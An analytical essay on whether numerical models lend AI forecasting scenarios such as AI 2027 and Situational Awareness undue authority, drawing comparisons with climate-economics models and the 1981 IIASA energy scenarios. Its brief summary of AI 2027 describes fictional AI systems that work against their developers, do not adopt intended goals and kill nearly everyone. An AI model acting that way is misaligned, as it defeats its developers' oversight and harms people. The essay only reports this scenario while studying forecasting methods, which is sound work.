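# Whether Quantitative Models Give AI Scenario Stories Authority They Have Not Earned

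## What a model-backed AI scenario is and what the dispute is about

A model-backed scenario is a story about how the future may go that comes with calculations or a simulation to support it. Two widely read examples about artificial intelligence are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month narrative by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Both describe a path of only a few years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Both then continue to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Both base part of their case on numbers. The dispute is about whether those numbers give readers evidence or make guesses seem better supported than they are.

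### AI 2027

*AI 2027* was first drafted in early 2024 and published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and had written a shorter forecast of the same kind in 2021. Three others wrote the content with him: Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who came from AI safety research and policy advocacy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts. The group's nonprofit is called the AI Futures Project.

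The story begins in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains a series of AI systems and uses each to speed up research on the next. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's latest system. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply, and it runs 200,000 copies. By October a whistleblower has leaked signs that a newer system is working against its makers, and a committee of officials and executives must choose whether to carry on. In the race ending they carry on, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending the company switches to a safer design, which turns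 out to work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* accompanies its story with a panel of figures, explanatory notes and five technical supplements. In the web edition, the panel sits beside the text and changes as the reader scrolls. For late 2026, it puts OpenBrain's annual revenue at $35 billion and AI's share of US power capacity at 2.5%. The notes open on a click and explain particular points, such as how the theft in the story works or why the team expects a superhuman coder in early 2027. The print edition includes them as Appendices A to W. The supplements are separate, longer documents for claims that the story could not justify in passing, and the project's *Research* page matches each one to a claim.

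| Supplement | Claim in the story that it backs |
|---|---|
| Compute | By 2027, AIs trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants at work inside the company |
| Timelines | A superhuman coder in 2027 |
| Takeoff | About one year from superhuman coder to general superintelligence |
| AI goals | Superhuman AIs do not take on the goals that their developers intend |
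| Security | Spies steal AI models and algorithmic secrets |

On that page, the story "predicts" each of these things, while the supplements on timelines, takeoff and security are meant to show only that they are plausible. A reader who never opens a supplement gets the stronger claim from the story's plain narration and may miss the weaker one.

The supplements were also used in different ways, as Lifland described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The compute figures came early and went more or less straight into the narrative. For AI goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and put the most likely one into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The takeoff work affected the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning.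 So the year in the title goes back to Kokotajlo's own estimate when drafting began, and the published timelines model came afterwards as a defence of it. People often reach a view first and check it later, and that is no fault in itself, but it is misleading to say "the model predicts 2027" when the date came before the model.

Lifland wrote the timelines supplement with Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting firm FutureSearch, and they published their simulation code with it. Anyone with some programming skill could run the simulation and change the inputs.

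The team was fairly candid about its uncertainty, though more so in some places than in others. In the preface to the print edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the work "guesswork", but also mention the "immense amount of background research" behind it. On the website, the team says that it tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. In one note, it warns that the forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the leap from research engineer to an AI better than all humans at everything might go about five times slower or faster than in the story. Readers have to click to open that note, but they can see the panel of figures without clicking.

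### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His essays fill 165 pages. A digest by Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), put them at 50,000 words in five chapters and warned readers of "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner says that everything in the essays comes from "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip" (San Francisco gossip).

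His central calculation can be done by hand. He counts orders of magnitude, or tenfold changes. In the condensed version that accompanied a talk at Stanford, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the computing power used for AI grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Over four years each gain comes to a factor of 100, and multiplied together they come to 10,000. He also adds "unhobbling", the gain from turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work, for which the abstract has no yearly figure. In his terms, OpenAI's models went from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he argues that another jump of that size makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

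The multiplication is sound if the trends hold, but translating a factor of 10,000 into a school grade is a judgment that careful arithmetic cannot verify. *Situational Awareness* has no simulation or code, so it is useful for seeing how much numbers can persuade readers without a formal model. If it convinced its readers as much as *AI 2027* did, simulation cannot explain why they were convinced. The comparison is rough because the two works also differ in author, date and political message.

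### The modelling terms

The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), has examples of most of the terms central to the dispute. It starts from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. The supplement uses an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means the model succeeded at about four in five tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

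The forecast ends at the superhuman coder. An AI system counts as one if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

A parameter is a number put into a model, whether measured or guessed. The 15 minutes was measured, but the time horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder is a guess, and Lifland and Jurkovic's guesses differ widely. Lifland's central figure is 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's is a month and a half. Other parameters are partly measured and partly guessed. For the horizon's doubling time, they looked at estimates of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months from different periods and task sets, and chose 4.5 months.

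The functional form is the shape of the equation that links a model's quantities, and the modeller chooses it before setting any parameter. For example, a time horizon of 15 minutes needs four doublings to reach four hours. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the rest take equally long (exponential growth), all four take 18 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, which is the supplement's version of superexponential growth, they take about fifteen and a half months. The difference is small over four doublings but large over twenty, which would take 90 months in the first case and about 40 in the second.

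A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, each time drawing the parameters at random from ranges the modeller chose. One run might pair a doubling time of three months with a required horizon of one month, and the next a doubling time of eight months with a required horizon of fifty years. Each run produces a date, and the dates together form a spread. With Lifland's ranges, the time-horizon model of April 2025 gave a central date of 2027 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. The interval roughly expresses, in calendar years, how unsure Lifland was about the inputs, given the growth curves he allowed, though on a chart it looks like the margin of error of a measurement.

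A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 8% to 2029, and leaves the rest for later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The title year of *AI 2027* was roughly the team's mode. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. These are all-things-considered forecasts, which forecasters reach by using their judgment to adjust a model's output. The supplement included them from the start, but the AI Futures Project didn't add a note to the front page until November 2025. The note, added "to prevent misunderstandings", explained that 2027 had been the mode and that the medians were later.

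### Unearned authority

A claim has unearned authority when its numbers lead readers to believe it more strongly than the evidence behind those numbers supports. Testing for this requires separating how much a text changes readers' beliefs from how much its evidence should change them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a superhuman coder will exist by a given date. She reads a model-backed scenario, studies the charts and raises her estimate to 25%. If the model, properly weighed, justifies an estimate of only 12%, then the evidence supports 2 points of her 15-point increase and the other 13 are unearned.

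The 15 is easy to measure by asking her before and after. The 12% is harder to establish, because nobody can look it up and two people who agree about every line of the code may still disagree about it. Researchers can get around this by holding the evidence fixed. They can show two groups the same claim and add to one version an equation or a decimal place that carries no information. Any extra belief in that group is unearned, whatever the right level of belief may be. Researchers can also test the model itself. If its date hardly changes when they vary the measured inputs but changes a lot when they vary the guessed ones, the model contains little evidence and the warranted shift is probably small.

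It also matters what caused the 13 points of excess belief. Suppose a similar reader gets the same story without any figures and also ends at 25%. Her excess belief is just as unsupported, but the numbers did not produce it, so any complaint should be about the storytelling. Readers can also err in the other direction. Someone who dismisses the charts and stays at 10% ends up 2 points too low.

### Three views

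Critics say that numbers make speculation look like science. One critic, a physicist, wants a model to have strong conceptual grounds or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it. The *AI 2027* team quotes and answers him in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Defenders reply that people have to guess about AI anyway, and that an explicit model at least lets others see and correct the guesses. The team writes that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Others credit or blame the story, rather than the model, for a scenario's influence. Lifland leans somewhat towards this view in the AXRP interview. He says that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that Alexander, who did the rewriting, was probably a very large contributor to the work's success.

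Critics assume that the numbers make readers more likely to believe a scenario, while people who think the story is what persuades readers doubt that the numbers add much. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the models produce anything their authors did not put in, whether enough people read the supplements to find the mistakes, and whether publication led to corrections. It matters to all three groups whether journalists and officials took away only a date from the two works or a date with its range.

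## The case that models make speculation look scientific

The complaint that numbers make speculation look like science is much older than the AI scenarios. Climate economists have argued about it in the most detail. Some of them use integrated assessment models, which combine models of the climate and the economy to estimate the costs of warming and climate policy. One output is the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. A government can weigh that figure against the cost of a regulation that cuts emissions.

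In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, repeated his earlier verdict that the models used to analyse climate policy are "close to useless" for that purpose, and added that this was generous. He argues that they create an impression of knowledge and precision that nobody has, and that policymakers then mistake the results for science. He does not oppose climate policy, and thinks the possibility of a catastrophe is the main reason for a strict one. But he says the models give no information about how likely a catastrophe is.

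### The damage function

His main example is the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. In DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, it looks like this:

GDP with warming = GDP without warming × 1 / (1 + aT + bT²)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius, and a and b are parameters. The fraction equals 1 with no warming, meaning no economic loss, and shrinks as T grows. Modellers choose a and b so that warming of one to four degrees costs a few percent of GDP, in line with what most economists expect.

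Pindyck objects first to the shape of the equation, which he says is "made up out of thin air". No economic theory implies a squared term, and it can't be estimated from data either. Economists have studied how weather affects harvests and output, but only over short periods and for small changes in temperature, and nobody has observed an economy 20 or 50 years after five degrees of warming.

To show how much the shape matters, he replaces T² with T³, as a modeller might who thought damage rises faster at high temperatures. For illustration, if a is zero in both versions and b is 0.003 with the square and 0.001 with the cube, the two curves agree at three degrees.

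| Warming | Loss of GDP with T² | Loss of GDP with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 3°C | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 5°C | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| 7°C | 12.8% | 25.5% |

Up to three degrees, the curves are so close that even good data would hardly distinguish them. At seven degrees, in the range where a catastrophe would lie, one curve gives twice the loss of the other. Pindyck considers both equations arbitrary and their results at high temperatures meaningless.

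Modellers often answer that they can handle this kind of doubt with a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose a modeller draws b at random between 0.002 and 0.004 and keeps the squared term. Every run then puts the loss at seven degrees between about 9% and 16%. More runs would never produce the 25.5% loss that the cubed term gives, because every run uses the same equation. The modeller has explored doubt about b but treated the equation as certain. Drawing the equation at random too would widen the spread, but somebody would then have to choose which equations to include and how to weight them, again without evidence.

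A second difficulty is that the modeller must choose the distribution that the random draws come from. In earlier work, Pindyck gave three plausible distributions for future warming the same mean and variance, yet they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a related problem with official British climate projections that included probabilities. The modellers had built the probability distribution from experts' opinions and used it as an input, but the reporting made it look like a result.

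Some inputs do have science behind them. The most important is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Pindyck expected it to stay largely unknown for the foreseeable future, because it depends on feedbacks that physicists understand poorly. That was somewhat too pessimistic, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range in 2021 from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The damage function has no comparable basis in physics, so his criticism of it is stronger.

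### The discount rate

The modeller also has to choose a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future dollar counts for less than a present one. Over a century, small differences in the rate have large effects. Damage of $100 in 100 years is worth about $37 today at 1%, $5.20 at 3% and $0.76 at 5%. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% cuts the value almost fifty-fold, even if the assumptions about the climate stay the same.

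Pindyck compares three well-known estimates of the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus, using the DICE model, got $11 a ton. Nicholas Stern, using PAGE, arrived at policies that imply more than $200. A US government working group got about $33. The models differed, but Pindyck attributes the gap mainly to Nordhaus's fairly high discount rate and Stern's low one. The costs of cutting emissions start now and most of the benefits come decades later, so the estimate depends mostly on how much the discount rate shrinks those benefits. The working group used 3%, which Pindyck describes as a middle figure that all its members could accept.

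Economists have respectable arguments for both high and low discount rates. Some think the rate should match what investors earn in financial markets, while others think it wrong to value people less because they will be born later. This disagreement is about ethics and method, and running a climate model doesn't help settle it. Pindyck thinks that anyone who has picked a discount rate already has an estimate, more or less, and that the model is "almost a distraction".

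That gives the modeller too much freedom. Modellers can choose a low discount rate to support strict climate policy or a high one to oppose it, then present their personal opinion as the output of a model. Pindyck doesn't accuse Nordhaus or Stern of doing this on purpose. His criticism holds either way, because readers who see only the final figure cannot tell whether the modeller chose the rate in good faith or to get a preferred answer.

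### The veneer

The best-known phrase in Pindyck's article is "veneer of scientific legitimacy". Integrated assessment models contain many equations, which outsiders find hard to judge individually and harder to judge together. The models turn assumptions into results, and because the models look scientific, people feel they should take the results seriously.

Pindyck's precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, a report from the early 1970s that used computer simulations to warn that the world would soon run out of resources. He thinks the underlying argument was short and bad: resources are finite, so they will run out, so economies will contract. It left out how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and to find substitutes. The simulations mostly restated this argument with growth rates added, but Pindyck thinks the press and public trusted them partly because they needed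 a computer. He does not put the climate models on the same level, since their builders try to use real climate science and economics.

The history may be right, but it makes a claim about readers that he doesn't support with any measurements. Many people in the 1970s feared shortages for reasons unrelated to computers, such as the 1973 oil crisis. To show that the simulations made the argument more convincing, someone would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who saw only the argument. His claims about equations and discount rates are much better supported than his claims about readers.

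His own proposal shows that he doesn't object to numbers themselves. He would ask experts for the chances of a few disasters 50 years from now, for example a 20% chance that GDP falls by 10%, a 10% chance that it falls by 30% and a 5% chance that it falls by half. Together, these give an expected loss of 7.5% of GDP. The analyst would then discount that loss to its present value and divide it by the tons of emissions the world would have to cut to avoid it. He admits that the result still rests on guesses, but a reader can quickly find each one.

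### Replies from the modellers

Pindyck's article appeared in 2017 in a journal symposium alongside two that defended the models. *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant, 2017) attributed much of the uncertainty to gaps in the science rather than to how modelers build their models. If so, abandoning the models won't help much, because a panel of experts would face the same gaps. Weyant also distinguished the highly simplified models that search for the best carbon price from more detailed ones that need not combine all damage into a single figure. Pindyck's criticism applies mainly to the simplified models.

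In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock (2017) argued that an agency weighing the costs and benefits of a rule has to put some value on carbon, because declining to choose one in effect sets it at zero, which everyone agrees is wrong. They therefore wanted the government to treat the figure as the current result of a process that experts review and update. They also pointed to new research on damage, such as the effects of heat on health, crime and labour productivity, and thought it misguided to drop the models just as better data were arriving.

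*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) makes an earlier version of the argument by comparing the models with five alternatives, including expert judgment. Metcalf and Stock wanted a method that used the best science, that others could replicate and review, and that courts would not regard as arbitrary. Each alternative failed several of these tests. Some people in the AI debate also defend the broader idea that a flawed model is better than none.

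Metcalf and Stock also disputed Pindyck's factual claim that the choice of model hardly matters beside the discount rate. They found the variation between models "particularly striking", with one of the three models that the government used consistently giving lower damage than the others. They also reproduced estimates that the US National Research Council published in 2009. At a 3% discount rate, the cost of carbon was $3 a ton if damage was relatively low and $30 if it was higher. Cutting the rate from 4.5% to 1.5% made the same tenfold difference. The size of the damage can therefore matter as much as the discount rate, but this doesn't undermine Pindyck's main charge, because damage is the input he says modellers make up.

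Neither reply really answers the worry that models make speculation look scientific. Even if the uncertainty comes from the science and agencies need a number anyway, readers could still trust that number too much.

### The official figure

The history of the American estimate gives some support to both sides. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards put no value on carbon, saying that published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that whatever the right value was, it was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton. According to Metcalf and Stock, it averaged $14, an estimate of worldwide damage, and zero, its low estimate of damage to the United States alone.

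Beginning in 2009, an interagency working group replaced such improvisation with a standard procedure. For each discount rate, it ran three models on five scenarios for population and economic growth, with 10,000 random draws of climate sensitivity for each combination, or 150,000 runs in all. It gave every model and scenario equal weight and reported the averages. Its 2016 update put the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $12 with a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. Agencies used these figures in cost-benefit analyses of many rules, the largest being the Clean Power Plan for power stations.

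President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017. His Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept the three models but counted only damage inside the United States, and it used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The official cost fell to between $1 and $7 a ton. In 2021 President Biden restored the group and its 2016 central estimate, adjusted for inflation to $51. In 2023 the EPA published a new central estimate of $190, using newer damage functions and a discount rate of 2%. The estimate was $340 at a rate of 1.5% and $120 at 2.5%. Trump disbanded the group again in January 2025, and that May the White House budget office told agencies to leave the cost of carbon out of their analyses unless a law required it. US agencies entered 2026 without an official figure for ordinary use.

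In 2017, officials cut the estimated social cost of carbon by more than four-fifths using the same models. They did it by changing whose losses counted and how much weight future losses received, which clearly illustrates Pindyck's point about freedom. The record also partly supports Metcalf and Stock, because the 2023 estimate used the kind of damage research they had expected to improve the models. But they had also wanted a process that politicians could not easily influence, and the United States did not get one.

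In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that institutions turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them, which helps explain why officials want such a figure even when experts doubt it. A rule limits what an official may decide, so a decision made under it looks less like a personal choice. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours, developed formal cost-benefit analysis under pressure from Congress, rival agencies and private companies that opposed its projects. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but they belonged to a secure elite and could more often rely on their own judgment.

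The same pressure appeared in 2014, when a federal judge overturned a coal mining lease in Colorado because the agency that granted it had ignored the cost of the emissions. The agency said that no standard method existed for estimating that cost, but the judge answered that the working group had one. On Porter's account, the working group's figure was valuable in court because it was a public standard, and it would have been just as useful if the true cost had been half as much or five times as much.

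### The IIASA energy scenarios

Pindyck argued mostly from the equations. Thirty years earlier, the physicist Bill Keepin had tested more directly how much a model contributes, by removing it and checking whether the results changed.

The study he examined was *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), which set out two scenarios for the world's energy supply up to 2030. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries worked on it over more than seven years at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, at a cost of about $6.5 million. The scenarios came from three computer models, which covered energy demand, energy supply and the wider economy. The supply model calculated the cheapest way to meet demand, within limits that the researchers set on how fast each resource or technology could grow. According to the published description, the researchers cycled results through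 the models several times until everything was consistent.

Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to work with the models and began to doubt them. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) describes how he combined the input assumptions in the most obvious way, using only a hand calculator. For oil, he used the cheapest category first, extracted it at the highest rate the inputs allowed, and moved to the next category when it ran out. He took demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given. He called the results "scenariettes" and expected them to resemble the IIASA scenarios only roughly.

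Keepin's curves matched the models' results almost exactly. For Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, his curves for oil, gas and coal ran through the points the computers had produced. For electricity in the high-growth scenario, the two sets of results were identical up to 2010 and differed only slightly after that. The models' outputs were mostly the researchers' own inputs restated. Keepin found almost no evidence for those inputs in the main report, which in places called them "guesstimates".

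Keepin also found that small changes could overturn the results. The scenarios gave a large role to the fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. This was because the inputs had cheap uranium running out around 2005, which raised the cost of electricity from ordinary reactors from $136 to $146 per kilowatt-year. The breeder cost $143, about 2% less, so the supply model added breeders as fast as the limits allowed. In the low scenario for Latin America, Keepin calculated that breeders would not appear before 2030 if cheap uranium made up 8.7% of the total supply instead of 1.6%. The study had drawn conclusions it called robust from projections like these, including one that implied the world should build a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years.

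Keepin (1984), in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, concluded that the IIASA study had "the appearance of analytical rigor" but rested on opinion. The sociologist Brian Wynne wrote a companion article about the institute, and he and Keepin published a joint analysis in *Nature* the same year. Wynne thought that analysts could not avoid mixing informal judgment with formal calculation, and he was concerned with how they described their work to the public. Keepin directed his criticism at the scenarios and praised much of the institute's other energy research. He also noted that many of the participating scientists had not worked on the scenarios and that some strongly disagreed with them.

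Wolf Häfele, who had led the IIASA study, and Hans-Holger Rogner replied to Keepin in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They said he had misunderstood the models, which were meant to keep a large set of assumptions consistent across seven world regions, not to forecast. In their account, the hard work had gone into the inputs. To set a limit on coal, for instance, the team had to consider what European mines could produce, what other regions would export and what the ports could handle. Once the limits were set, it was easy to follow them with a calculator. Keepin had also complained that analysts made key adjustments informally in their heads, which Häfele and Rogner called "a virtue, not a vice".

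Häfele and Rogner also tested one of Keepin's examples. He had argued that a 16% rise in nuclear costs, along with slightly more coal, would eliminate nuclear power in North America by 2030. When they reran the supply model with these changes, coal's share rose, but the run did not reproduce his result. His shortcut could evidently miss constraints that the full model included.

This is a reasonable defence of using models, but making it means conceding the main point. If the work was in the inputs, readers needed to see the reasons for them, and Keepin could not find those reasons in the main report. The study had also promised decision-makers a "factual basis" for energy policy, a phrase that poorly describes a consistency check on judgments. More than ten years after the study came out, Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, still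 wrote of the reverberations of Keepin's and Wynne's articles.

### The charge against AI scenarios

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal brought a similar charge against *AI 2027*. He objects to combining a rough model with a speculative story and promoting the result as rigorous research, though he accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise and has written speculative stories himself. A casual reader who sees the data and graphs will assume that the forecast extends solid evidence, or that its authors understand what drives progress in AI. He thinks neither is true, and he was worried because he had seen people make life decisions based on the forecast. He also found faults in the code behind the timelines supplement, but his charge does not depend on them, because bug-free code can still run an equation that nobody has good reason to believe.

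A newsletter post, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, is harsher. It complains of "speculative fiction" that is "dressed up as rigorous analysis" and accuses the project of "mathiness", a word that the economist Paul Romer popularized in 2015 for mathematics that gives cover to a loose argument. The post also says that the project fails to quantify its uncertainty. That criticism is unfair, because the main output of the timelines supplement is a spread of dates. Someone who agreed with Pindyck would have nearly the opposite worry, that such a spread makes people think somebody has measured the uncertainty.

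Much of Pindyck's argument carries over to the timelines supplement, where the growth curve corresponds to his damage function. The exponential and superexponential versions lead to very different dates, and in April 2025 there was not enough data to tell which was right. Lifland and Jurkovic included both in their simulation, but they weighted them by their own judgment. They also guessed the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. And the model came after the story's date had been chosen, which fits Pindyck's warning about calculations made to back up an existing opinion.

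A bad guess can move the estimated cost of carbon much further than it can move the AI forecast. Lifland's central figure for the required horizon was 80 times Jurkovic's, but a factor of 80 is only a little more than six doublings, which take about 28 months at 4.5 months each. That is still a long time for a story that gives a specific year, but it is a much smaller disagreement than the one over the horizon. Compounding has the opposite effect with carbon, where a modest disagreement over the discount rate leads to a huge one over the cost.

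Lifland did not simply use the model to confirm the story. His published median was three years later than the central date from his time-horizon model, and he would have had little reason to publish a later date if he had only wanted the model to make the story look authoritative. However, the later date was in a supplement, and the story's title had the earlier one.

*AI 2027* was also far easier to inspect than the IIASA scenarios. Keepin worked inside the institute and used its computer printouts, while titotal could download the simulation code and study it in his spare time. Pindyck's description of a black box therefore fits *AI 2027* poorly, although open code doesn't make the equations any better founded. His comparison with climate damage in the distant future also fits poorly, because nobody can check a damage function for seven degrees of warming. Everyone will know before long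 whether a superhuman coder existed by the end of 2027, although too late to help people who changed their plans in 2025.

The working group's figure and *AI 2027* differ most in official standing. The figure went into federal rules, and a judge overturned a lease because an agency had ignored it. No agency had to use the dates in *AI 2027*, so whatever authority they had came from readers who chose to believe them. Porter's explanation fits this only in part. Like the Corps of Engineers, a small nonprofit has to persuade strangers who have no particular reason to trust it. But the Corps gained trust by committing to a fixed rule, while the *AI 2027* forecasters openly adjusted their model's output by judgment. Because *AI 2027* had no official role, its model also reached readers without review by a court or public consultation.

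*Situational Awareness* is harder to fit into these critics' argument. Aschenbrenner's central calculation has almost everything that Pindyck asks of a model. It is short, and a reader can multiply 100 by 100 and see where the argument moves from arithmetic to a judgment that compares AI models to preschoolers and high-schoolers. It also didn't need a computer, which Pindyck believes helped *The Limits to Growth* impress people. If the essays had unearned authority, it must have come from something other than a complicated model, perhaps the charts or Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI.

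## The case that explicit models open assumptions to criticism

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo argue that the future of AI is too uncertain for a physicist's standards, but that people still have to make decisions that depend on it. They write that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", meaning unaided intuition, which they think even a flawed model can improve. They also say they never asked anyone to trust the model completely.

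### Deciding under uncertainty

Lifland gives the example of a person deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career, so it is worth less if AGI is close. A student might guess that there is a 10% chance of AGI before she graduates, in which case she would regret enrolling, and decide to enroll anyway. She might instead refuse to guess and ignore AGI as too speculative, but Lifland points out that she would then be acting as if it were far away. If she avoided every costly commitment because the future is uncertain, she would be acting as if AGI might well be near.

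Her guess doesn't have to be precise. Suppose she would gain as much from the degree if AGI came late as she would lose if it came early. She should then enrol if she thinks the chance of early AGI is below 50%, so guesses of 10% and 20% lead to the same decision.

Lifland lists five things that people can base such a decision on:

1. A quantitative model of when AGI will arrive
2. Intuitive adjustments to a model of that kind
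3. A numerical forecast that comes straight from intuition
4. Thinking about when AGI will arrive, but without numbers
5. Not thinking about it, and hoping that it affects the decision somehow

He mostly uses models and adjusts them, but he accepts a purely intuitive number when the decision is too small to justify building a model or the problem is hard to break into parts. He also thinks careful thought without numbers is much better than no thought. Part of his case for models over intuition is that his recent models seem to him far superior to his earlier estimates. That is weak evidence while nobody knows which of his estimates is closest to the truth.

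titotal declined to offer a rival forecast because he thought precise yearly predictions would only make people overconfident. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland broadly agrees but finds the advice hard to follow without numbers. If extreme uncertainty means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, there is a 0.3% chance it arrives during a student's three-year degree, and the student can ignore it. The chance could easily be ten or twenty times higher if extreme uncertainty means giving at least a little weight to what people who run AI companies expect.

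Lifland and Kokotajlo also compare their project to war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Military planners can't predict how such a war would go, but they play it out to be better prepared and less surprised. This comparison is a better defense of the story in *AI 2027* than of the timelines supplement. A Taiwan war game usually takes the invasion as given and explores what follows. Planners don't use it to estimate the year China will invade, and they would still learn a lot from a game set in 2027 if they thought 2035 more likely.

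### Reasons for publishing

These arguments would justify building a model without publishing it. Lifland and Kokotajlo published theirs so that readers could see where their dates came from, even if the modelling had serious flaws, and so that others could criticise it and build on it.

Kokotajlo gives the example of a published analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, that he strongly disagreed with. When he went through the details, he found that Sanders expected transformative AI to need 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power to run than GPT-4. He told Sanders he thought this was far too high, and they had what he calls a productive exchange. If Sanders had published only his conclusion, Kokotajlo would have known that they disagreed but not how much of the disagreement came from this one input.

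Lifland and Kokotajlo also wanted predictions they could check early. Nobody can test a date alone until it arrives, but a simulation also predicts intermediate values, such as the time horizon AI systems will reach by a given year or how much they will speed up programmers. If the real values are lower, forecasters can push the date back before it passes. This requires somebody to keep measuring, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up on time horizons by 2027 because it costs far more to create very long tasks and time people doing them. He would have preferred to track how much AI speeds up coding, but nobody had a good series of measurements.

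### A model that readers can change

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) announced a new model and an interactive website. The model's first main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. Visitors to the website can explore a diagram of the model's parts, see the team's forecasts and enter their own parameters. The announcement says that only some parameters have data behind them and that the rest are "intuitive guesses", which readers can change if they disagree.

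Readers can also change the shape of the growth curve on the website. Kokotajlo reported that with his own parameters and superexponential growth, the automated coder arrives in about 2029. With exponential growth and everything else the same, it arrives in 2034. If he also assumes that time horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date becomes 2030. Readers can therefore find out that the choice of curve moves the date by five years and that a faster trend cancels most of the difference, which they could not learn from a printed date alone.

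A reader who changes one setting may also not realise that another should change with it. When Kokotajlo changed the curve, he wasn't sure that he should have left his other parameters alone, because a different curve also changes how he interprets time horizons, and so how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

The website also lets readers adjust only the factors that the modellers included. Lifland moved his own median from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. Adjusting the existing settings would not have shown a reader that a separate one for data was missing.

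The new model influenced at least one of its makers. When its results clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition, he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast to later dates, so he was not just using the model to back up what he already thought. But his record doesn't clearly favour modelling. He says that he has learned to trust his intuition a decent amount, and that his 2021 forecast, which he thinks has held up well, was almost entirely intuitive.

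### Epstein's general argument

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) makes the same case for modelling in general. When people ask Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies and epidemics, why anyone should build models, he likes to reply that they are modellers themselves. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is using a model, but it is usually implicit, so nobody can see its assumptions or check whether they fit together. If someone asks whether he can validate his model, Epstein asks whether they can validate theirs. Since everyone uses models, the choice is between implicit and explicit ones.

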